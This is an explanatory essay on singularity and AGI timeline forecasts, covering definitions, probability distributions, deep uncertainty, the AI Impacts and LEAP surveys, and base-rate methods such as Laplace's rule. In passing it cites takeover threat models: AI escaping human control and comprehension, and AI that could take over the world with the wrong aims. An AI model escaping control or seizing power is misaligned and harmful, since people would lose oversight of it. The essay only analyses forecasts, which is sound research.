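# Forecasting the Singularity: Why Dates Are Hard to Estimate and How People Guess at an Unfamiliar Threat

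## What a singularity forecast claims, and what deep uncertainty means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by machines more intelligent than humans, becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point where a function is undefined, and from physics, where it means the centre of a black hole. Mathematicians, novelists, engineers and company heads have written about the technological singularity since the 1950s, and many have predicted a date for it. Researchers call such a forecast a timeline. Some of the dates have passed, others are decades away, and some people expect the singularity never to happen.

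Singularity dates are hard to estimate partly because the word is unclear. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, told a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took this to mean that AI can now improve itself. In December Altman described humanity as "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, explained the term as a point where AI escapes human control and comprehension, and added that it has no agreed measurable threshold. Altman may have moved the event from the present into the future within five months, or he may have been talking about two different events.

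### Three claims under one word

The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have used the word first. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Von Neumann apparently meant ordinary progress, without superhuman machines.

The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea of a singularity. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought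 it more probable than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The first step is hard to dispute given the definition, but the explosion needs a further condition, because each round of improvement might be harder than the one before. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. He wrote that each improvement must set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is k, one initial improvement leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. With k = 0.9, the total is 10 and the process dies out. With k = 1.1, the total keeps growing until the process meets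 some physical limit. Good did not estimate k. He guessed only that if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible, one could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost.

A later paper, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, splits the loop according to whether the AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because each round consists of training a new model, and the chip production loop has the longest because it requires building factories. Someone who thinks better software is enough for an explosion therefore has reason to expect a faster one than someone who thinks it also requires new factories.

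Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". Vinge's own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed use of the idea to January 1983, in *Omni* magazine, but people usually cite a talk he gave ten years later. In that talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, whether from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He was interested in how this would affect foresight. Past that point, people would have to discard their models of the world, and writers of technically careful science fiction were already running into "an opaque wall across the future".

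In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the Singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expected people to merge with their machines. His dates were 2029 for human-level AI and about 2045 for the Singularity, and he kept them in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He also treats the limit on foresight as temporary, because he expects people to enhance their own minds fast enough to adapt.

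Kurzweil is clear that growth rates stay finite. An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so no point on it stands out as the singularity. The "knee" that seems to show on a graph shifts with the scale of the axis, so anyone who wants a date has to pick a height on the curve. According to the research project AI Impacts, Kurzweil picks the time when the computing capacity produced in one year is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. If that capacity doubled every year, choosing a million times instead would bring the date forward by about ten years, because a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings.

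Yudkowsky's essay separates these ideas into accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the "event horizon", which is Vinge's limit on foresight. The ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. If technology follows curves so smooth that we can predict what will exist in 2099, then no intelligence explosion departs from those curves before then, and 2099 is not beyond Vinge's horizon. Popular writers often take the date from Kurzweil, the speed from Good and the unpredictability from Vinge, without noticing that the combination may be inconsistent.

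### Foreseeing the aftermath and dating the event

Being unable to foresee life after the singularity is different from being unable to say when it will come, though it is easy to infer the second from the first. Voters know the date of an election but not its result. Seismologists can describe in some detail what a large earthquake would do to a city, but they cannot predict the year it will happen.

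Vinge thought the aftermath of the singularity was unknowable, but he still estimated roughly when it would arrive: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." These views are consistent because the chips, money and research that would bring about the singularity come before it, when people still run the world and can measure it.

The separation gets weaker near the threshold. If AI systems do a large share of the research that leads up to it, people may misjudge how fast the last stretch will go. Vinge expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers who took it. In the interview that Sanders reported, Altman said that it is hard to have an intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. This is a reason to distrust precise claims about the final months or years, but it doesn't make 2040 a better estimate than 2090.

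### A date as a probability for each year

Vinge's window is more informative than a single year, but "surprised" is not a number. A complete forecast gives, for each year t, the probability f(t) that the event happens in that year. Adding these up gives F(t), the probability that it has happened by the end of year t. The median is the first year in which F(t) reaches 50%, and the 10% date is the first year in which it reaches 10%. The yearly hazard is the probability that the event happens in year t, given that it has not happened earlier:

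h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t − 1))

Take an invented forecaster who, at the start of 2027, believes that the hazard is 5% in every year.

| Year | Probability in that year | Probability by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2028 | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| 2029 | 4.5% | 14.3% |
| 2040 | 2.6% | 51.2% |
| 2071 | 0.5% | 90.1% |

The forecaster gives the singularity a 10% chance of happening by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2040, the median date. The most likely single year is 2027, with a 5% chance. A journalist could honestly report any of these three years as the forecast.

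Now suppose that 2036 ends and the event has not happened. The forecaster gave that a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power), so it hardly refutes the forecast. If the forecaster still believes in a 5% annual hazard, the median is now 2050, ten years later than before. The date has receded without any change of mind, so a receding date is not by itself a reason to mock a forecaster.

Real forecasts have less regular shapes. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It estimates when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaks in 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, the 10% date is 2027 and the 90% date is some time after 2050. The probability is 28% for the current US presidential term, 35% for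 the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later.

Those figures also give hazards. The chance is 28% for the current term. If that term passes without the event, the chance is 35/72, or 49%, for the next one, and if that passes too, it is 13/37, or 35%, for the third. The hazard rises and then falls. A natural reading is that a long wait would be evidence that today's methods had stalled, a conclusion the forecaster with the constant 5% never draws. The phrase "about 2030" omits all of this, and Ord complains that a policymaker who hears "four years" will understand something like three to five. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI powerful enough to double the rate of scientific and technological progress and, if it had the wrong aims, to take over the world. His 80% range runs from 3 years to 100.

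### Judging a stated probability

These numbers are credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. They are not frequencies, since the event will happen once or not at all. Nobody can check a single credence against the world unless it is 0 or 100%, but one can check a person's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated person gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

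The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, so Good's "more probable than not" forecast missed. But a calibrated person who says 55% is wrong 45% of the time, so one miss shows little. Judging forecasters takes many resolved forecasts of the same kind. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the lack of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, have the best documented calibration. But most of their questions resolved within a year or so, and it is unclear how much of their skill carries over to an event that may be decades away.

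A forecaster can also judge a case by its own details, which is the inside view, or by the record of similar cases, which is the outside view. One paragraph of Vinge's talk contains both. Vinge takes the inside view when he infers from the steady progress of computer hardware that superhuman intelligence will arrive within thirty years. He then gives the outside view by citing the writer Charles Platt, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. Vinge responded by naming specific calendar years, so that the predicted date could not keep moving later. This makes his claim easier to score but doesn't answer Platt's objection that people who reason this way have a poor record.

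### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty. Risk covers cases in which people can calculate the chances, from the symmetry of a die or from the records of thousands of insured houses. Uncertainty covers cases that offer no such basis. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice suggesting that the distinction can matter in practice, even if a person can always assign some probability and act on it.

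An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion unknown to the player. Before drawing one ball, the player chooses between winning $100 if it is red and winning $100 if it is black. Most people choose red. The player then chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. Most people now choose black or yellow, knowing that exactly 60 balls win.

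Both choices look sensible, but no single set of probabilities is consistent with both. Suppose the player wants the better chance of winning and assigns probabilities r, b and y to red, black and yellow. Preferring red to black then implies r > b. Preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow implies b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r.

Some decision theorists regard the pattern as a mistake. Others, including Ellsberg, have defended it as a reasonable dislike of unknown odds. Either way, it shows that equal probabilities can have different grounds. A player with no reason to favour black over yellow would give each colour a probability of one third, but the figure for red is based on a count of the balls, while the figure for black reflects a lack of information about how the rest divide between black and yellow. Two people who both give some AI milestone a 10% chance by 2030 can likewise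 have different grounds for that figure.

The urn is too simple a model of the singularity. The player knows how the draw works, which colours can come out and what each one pays, and lacks only some of the probabilities. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) developed methods for problems in which much more is unknown, with sustainable development over the coming century as its example. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines the condition as one in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that relate the driving forces, the probability distributions for the key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* (Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot, 2016) also includes disagreement about the boundaries of the system and about which outcomes matter. Because RAND's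 definition covers disagreement as well as ignorance, a committee may face deep uncertainty even when each member feels sure of a date.

### Singularity dates against the definition

People have disagreed about the models from early on. Vinge reported on a 1992 workshop about building a thinking machine, where a minority believed that the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, which might leave the hardware ten orders of magnitude short. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten million, or about 23 years if computing power doubles annually. Vinge conceded that if the second group was right, hardware progress might level off before reaching the brain's power, and the singularity might never come. People still disagree despite having more evidence. Sarma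 and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

Disagreement about probabilities is harder to establish, because people who quote different dates are often predicting different events. One comparison in Ord's essay for Forethought avoids this problem. In 2023, three AI forecasters, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, all estimated when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, though their distributions overlapped a good deal. Since then, Kokotajlo has moved his estimate later and Erdil has moved his earlier. Ord suggests that averaging the three distributions would be a reasonable approach. It may be, but the average depends on choosing these three people and weighting them equally, and no track record on this question supports either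 choice.

To put a monetary value on the outcome, Good took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, multiplied it by a million for an ultraintelligent machine, and noted that "the sign is uncertain". Vinge thought human extinction was possible but also imagined a universe of benevolent gods. Such disagreements mostly affect how to respond to a forecast date, but they can also affect the date itself. Ord's threshold is the point at which AI dramatically changes civilisation, for example by making half of all people permanently unemployable. Estimating when that would happen requires predicting both what the machines can do and how employers, voters and governments will respond.

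Singularity dates therefore meet every part of the definition, though forecasters are not totally ignorant about them. Sarma and colleagues see predictive signal in the growth of computing power, in investment and in the regular gains from training larger models. Researchers disagree about how to express this knowledge. Ord uses a single, very broad distribution, while some theorists would use a range of distributions instead. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that predictions made under these conditions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

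### What goes into a date

A date for the singularity, whatever its form, depends on a target, past cases, a trend and a judge. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has all four. The target is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any of several routes. The past cases are limited to an analogy with the rise of humankind and Platt's reminder about earlier enthusiasts. The trend is the growth of computer hardware. The judge is Vinge, who decided how long the software would take once the hardware was ready and how late a date would have to be to surprise him.

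Changing any one of these changes the forecast. If Vinge had given Platt's point more weight, his window would have been later or wider. If the hardware curve flattens early enough, there may be no date. The choice of target alone can make a large difference. Working from the same curves, Kurzweil puts human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity sixteen years later. Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem with terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

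## How definitions and question wording move the date

Since 2016 AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, asking when machines will outperform people. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The organisers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question, so when two large groups give very different dates, the wording is probably the cause.

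For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed people who had published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at one of six top venues. The questions covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving a famous open problem in mathematics, along with a few occupations and human-level performance in general. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability.

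### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), and when they could do the same for every occupation (full automation of labour). Both questions included an instruction to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and the words "Think feasibility, not adoption."

| Milestone | 10% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2022 survey) | 50% chance (2023 survey) |
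|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2164 | 2116 |

The two medians from 2023 are 69 years apart, which is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than HLMI, and its probability by any given year should be at least as high. In the survey, the probability of HLMI by 2047 is 50%, but the probability of full automation doesn't reach even 20% until 2051, as Adamczewski calculated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024).

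Fitting a job's tasks together is itself a task, so the need for it doesn't make a job more than its tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people, including AI research, to make so little difference for several generations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in the 2016 round gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within 30 years of HLMI. Yet the gap between the two milestones was more than sixty years in that round and again in 2022.

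Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they list some possible ones. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so people who expect a war or a collapse might give a later date for full automation. This probably does not explain the whole difference. If d is the probability of such a disruption, L(2047) should still be at least (1 − d) × 50%. For that to fall below 20%, d has to exceed 60%, which would be a strange belief for a group in which 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones.

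The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of the hardest case first could well have made their date for full automation later. They most often named computer and mathematical jobs, their own line of work, followed by the sciences. These answers are also some evidence against the idea that "occupations" made people think of physical labour and "tasks" did not.

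Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would replace everyone. This is plausible because even the published RAND review by Sarma and colleagues makes that mistake, describing the full-automation estimate as one that requires economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out.

### What the shifts between surveys can tell

Between 2022 and 2023, the median for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier. In the previous six years, the HLMI date had moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060. The wording stayed nearly the same throughout, so these changes are better evidence about researchers' opinions than any single date is. The organisers widened the pool from two venues to six in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect.

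The 48-year shift is less dramatic than it looks. By Adamczewski's figures, the probability of full automation rises from 20% in 2051 to 50% in about 2110, or roughly half a percentage point a year. At that rate, a modest change in people's probabilities moves the median by decades. The nearer milestones moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year.

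The title of AI Impacts' 2024 survey results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that the expected dates moved earlier again. Even those answers are now about two years old.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Each respondent also got one of two forms of question. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. In the fixed-years form, they gave the probabilities for specified numbers of years. Adamczewski lists the median answers from 2023.

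| Form of question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 5, 20 and 50 years | 40, 70 and 100 years |
| Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (for full automation: 10, 20 and 50) | 10%, 30% and 50% | 0%, 2% and 10% |

In the HLMI column, a 50% chance is 20 years away when people choose the year and 40 years away when they choose the probability, although someone with a settled view would describe the same curve either way. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the figures were 17 and 34 years. Using only one form of the question would have produced a date of either 2040 or 2057. The published 2047 comes from giving both forms equal weight, because nobody knows which is more accurate.

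The same thing happens with more ordinary milestones. About 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier when asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople. When the other group was asked how likely AI was to have this ability by 2043, half said 50% or less.

Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing within a single definition at 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17 years here. The framing effect is still too small to explain the change since 2022, because even the later figure, 34 years, is shorter than the 37 years that the 2022 survey found with both forms combined.

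Wording does not always matter this much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that four different questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction drew similar answers in 2023. The median was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. (Asking for odds in place of percentages, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in another survey, can change such answers enormously.)

### From three points to one curve

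An analyst has to draw a curve through each person's three points and then combine the curves to turn thousands of answers into a date such as 2047. Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data using other methods for both steps.

Grace and colleagues fitted each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves with two adjustable numbers. Two numbers are enough to match two points exactly, but usually not three, so the fitted curve has to miss somewhere. They chose the curve with the smallest squared error,

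Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability that the respondent gave at point i and qᵢ is the probability on the curve. This measure is too forgiving near 0 and 100%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98%. The squared error is about 0.01, the same as for a curve that shows 60% where the respondent said 50%. But the respondent had left a one-in-ten chance that the event would take longer, and the curve cut that to one in 5,000.

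Adamczewski prefers the logarithmic loss,

−Σ [pᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)]

which punishes false certainty much more. Measured by how far each error raises the loss above its minimum, turning 90% into 99.98% is about 26 times as bad as turning 50% into 60%. Adamczewski also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points. After all this the combined forecast hardly moved, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

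How to combine the curves matters more. Averaging the years doesn't work well because a few people entered enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Grace and colleagues instead averaged everyone's probabilities for each calendar year.

That average barely changes when a small probability gets much smaller. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the mean only falls to 5.05%. Some statisticians recommend the geometric mean of the odds, which falls from 3.2% to 1.0% in the same example. That method doesn't work here because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer moves the whole result to that extreme.

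Adamczewski used the median instead. Suppose five people give chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% that AI will reach some milestone by 2060. The mean is about 32% and the median is 5%, and both are valid summaries. In the survey data, the median is below the mean for earlier dates and above it for later ones, so the combined forecast looks more confident. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, the answers cluster near zero and near certainty, so an average of 50% would describe almost nobody's view.

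Adamczewski's most debatable step was to pool the answers about tasks with those about occupations, weighting them equally, on the grounds that both questions describe the same event.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

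Using the older method, Adamczewski gets a date of 2110 for full automation, six years before the published date. The pooled forecast reaches 80% sooner than either of the separate forecasts. Pooling alone can't cause that; it comes from using the median. This choice has a large effect on the numbers, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

Part of the case for pooling is how people quote the survey. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both that and the date for full automation, so most readers saw only the earlier of two figures that ought to agree. Pooling would stop writers from picking the date they prefer. Grace and colleagues already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree, so they have little basis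 for objecting in principle. Still, the pooled date of 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers that can't both be right, and it would change if AI Impacts weighted the two questions differently.

Adamczewski's other proposal, to show how widely the respondents differ, is easier to accept. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%. The much narrower shaded band in the original graphs shows only how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of opinion.

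### What a panel will agree on

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the more detailed definition of AGI that the institute wrote for the April and May 2026 wave. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

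The institute first asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% in both groups. The institute then asked for the year, assuming that this happens. On that assumption, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

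Dropping the condition makes the date later. Multiplying the median answers, which is only an approximation, gives 80% × 50%, or a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. A headline that reads "experts expect AGI by 2050" omits the 20% chance that the condition isn't met. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to be 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. The panel as a whole therefore gives agreement an even chance by around 2057 or 2058.

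LEAP's date of 2050 for AGI is close to the 2047 for HLMI, but this may be a coincidence and doesn't show that researchers broadly agree. LEAP's AGI needs no robots and may cost five times as much as a person, while HLMI covers every task and has to be cheaper than a person. Both differences should make LEAP's date earlier. But LEAP's system also has to be on sale, and a majority of the panel has to recognise it as AGI, which should make the date later. The respondents differ as well, and they answered more than two years apart. The institute's own article also has a footnote with a different definition, in which AI has to beat "top human performance" and not just the 90th percentile.

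Asking about the panel's future opinion has caused trouble before. In the first wave, in 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each description as the best match. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the results, reported that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of rapid progress. That November, a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Forecasting that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote, for example, is different from giving him a 55% chance of winning.

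Two hypothetical panelists, Anna and Ben, are asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid". Anna is sure it will be 23%. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both can answer 23%, because that is the average of Ben's two outcomes, so readers can't tell from the published figure which belief a panelist held. Yet Anna sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while Ben sees a 23% chance. Ben could also reasonably answer 0%, the share he thinks most likely.

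One of the report's authors replied that asking people to predict a group's judgement is an established method, and that it lets the institute reward accurate answers. That is an advantage, because nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly but the institute can count votes. The answer still isn't the probability of rapid progress, though. By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert predicts 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the best match for progress.

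The post also complained that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. Panelists who expected stagnation had no option that described it, and the label "slow" may have led them to predict faster progress. The author answered that the wording "best matching" lets the slow scenario cover anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario.

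The 2026 question about AGI avoids the confusion over vote shares because it asks for the probability of a definite event, a majority of the panel agreeing. But it measures when the panel will agree rather than when AGI will arrive, so a panelist has to guess how strictly colleagues will apply the definition and how long they will take to be convinced. Someone who expects a qualifying system in 2035 and ten years of argument about it should answer 2045.

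### Disagreement under a fixed definition

Respondents still disagree considerably when they all answer the same question in the same form. Among those in 2023 who gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the 15th percentile was 7 years away (2030) and the 85th was 50 years away (2073), with about three in ten respondents outside that range. This 43-year spread is well over twice the effect of asking for probabilities instead of years, but smaller than the gap between asking about tasks and asking about occupations.

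Many respondents seemed unaware of how much their forecasts differed. Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, and 44% said "Not much". Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others.

Individual experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the report on LEAP's first results, attributes about half of the total variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. These figures cover all the questions, not just those about AGI. If they also hold for timelines, agreement on a central date would remove only about half of the variation.

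Some of the widest gaps between dates in the current debate arise because forecasters use different milestones. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. That milestone covers one occupation, while LEAP's covers every mainly non-physical one, so the 2027 and 2050 dates do not contradict each other.

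Forecasts that share a definition are harder to find than they seem. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts how well-known researchers and forecasting groups have changed their forecasts for what it treats as a single milestone. That milestone is "all cognitive labor" in the title but "most cognitive labor" in the chart's caption.

The forecast by Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, that Ord reproduces is a closer comparison with LEAP. It is for AI that matches top human experts, which is, if anything, a higher bar than the 90th percentile. A higher bar should give a later date, yet the forecast's median of 2030 is twenty years before LEAP's. LEAP's requirement that a majority of the panel agree might account for a few of those years. The evidence has also changed since the LEAP panelists answered. Six months later, Lifland and colleagues moved their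 dates earlier because the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration.

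## Estimating from base rates

People often estimate probabilities from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in similar cases. If an insurer tracks a thousand houses for a year and four catch fire, it can estimate the yearly risk of fire at 0.4%. Nobody has built AGI, so dividing successes by attempts gives a probability of zero. That can't be a sound method, because it would have given every invention a probability of zero until someone made it.

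### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace's answer also works for an unbroken run of failures. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success, and suppose that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible (an application of the principle of indifference). For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average over all values of p is

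∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

By the same reasoning, the average chance of n + m failures is 1 / (n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1 / (n + 1) gives the chance that n failures are followed by m more, which is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). In all other cases there is at least one success, so

P(success within m more trials) = m / (n + m + 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting each year without AGI since then as a failure gives 70 failures by the end of 2026, and the estimated chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

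Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains Laplace's rule of succession through imaginary observations. Someone who believes that success and failure are both possible adds one "virtual" success and one "virtual" failure to the real record, then divides the number of successes by the total number of observations. After 70 years of failure and no successes, the chance of success next year is 1/72.

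The rule gives AGI even odds of arriving within 71 more years, by 2097. If 2027 passes without AGI, the median moves to 2099. With a constant hazard, the median would move by only one year, but under this rule each year without AGI also lowers the estimate of p.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows why it is a mistake to assume that something will probably last about as long as it already has, a shortcut people often use. People know before a building goes up that most buildings stand for decades, so one that has stood for a month is unlikely to fall within the next month.

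The rule makes the same mistake with AI. In 1956 there were no failures to count, so it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research, 91% within ten years and 98% within fifty. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, rising to 99% with monthly trials and falling to 83% with two-year trials. The length hardly matters now, as all three versions give between 12% and 13% for the coming decade. That agreement doesn't make the figure right, because the rule still counts only the failures since 1956 and leaves out the good reason people already had to think that ambitious research takes a long time.

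### Davidson's repair

Davidson wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Davidson asked what someone should believe about AGI in 2021 if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much research and computing had gone into AI, and whether AGI had arrived.

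Davidson first replaced the opening 50% with a lower "first-trial probability", 1/N. In terms of imaginary observations, this means adding one success and N − 1 failures, and the formula becomes

P(success within m more trials) = m / (n + m + N − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. With N = 300, the chance for the ten years after 2026 is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

| First-trial probability | Years from 1956 to even odds | Chance within the first 50 years | Chance in 2027–2036, after 70 failures |
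|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 98% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 51% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 34% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 14% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 | 1.6% | 0.3% |

Davidson favoured a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as a central guess. The last column cannot exceed 10/80, or 12.5%, however high the first-trial probability is, so Laplace's answer is close to the maximum for this version of the method.

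A higher first-trial probability can lead to a lower forecast if AGI might be impossible. Suppose someone starts with a 20% credence that AGI is impossible and puts the other 80% on Laplace's rule, which sets the first-trial probability at 1/2. Seventy failures are certain if AGI is impossible but had only a 1/71 chance under the rule, so the credence in impossibility rises to 95% and the chance of AGI in the next ten years falls to 0.7%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the failures are much less surprising. The credence in impossibility rises only to 24%, and the ten-year chance is 2.0%.

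The number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly a person holds the initial estimate. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

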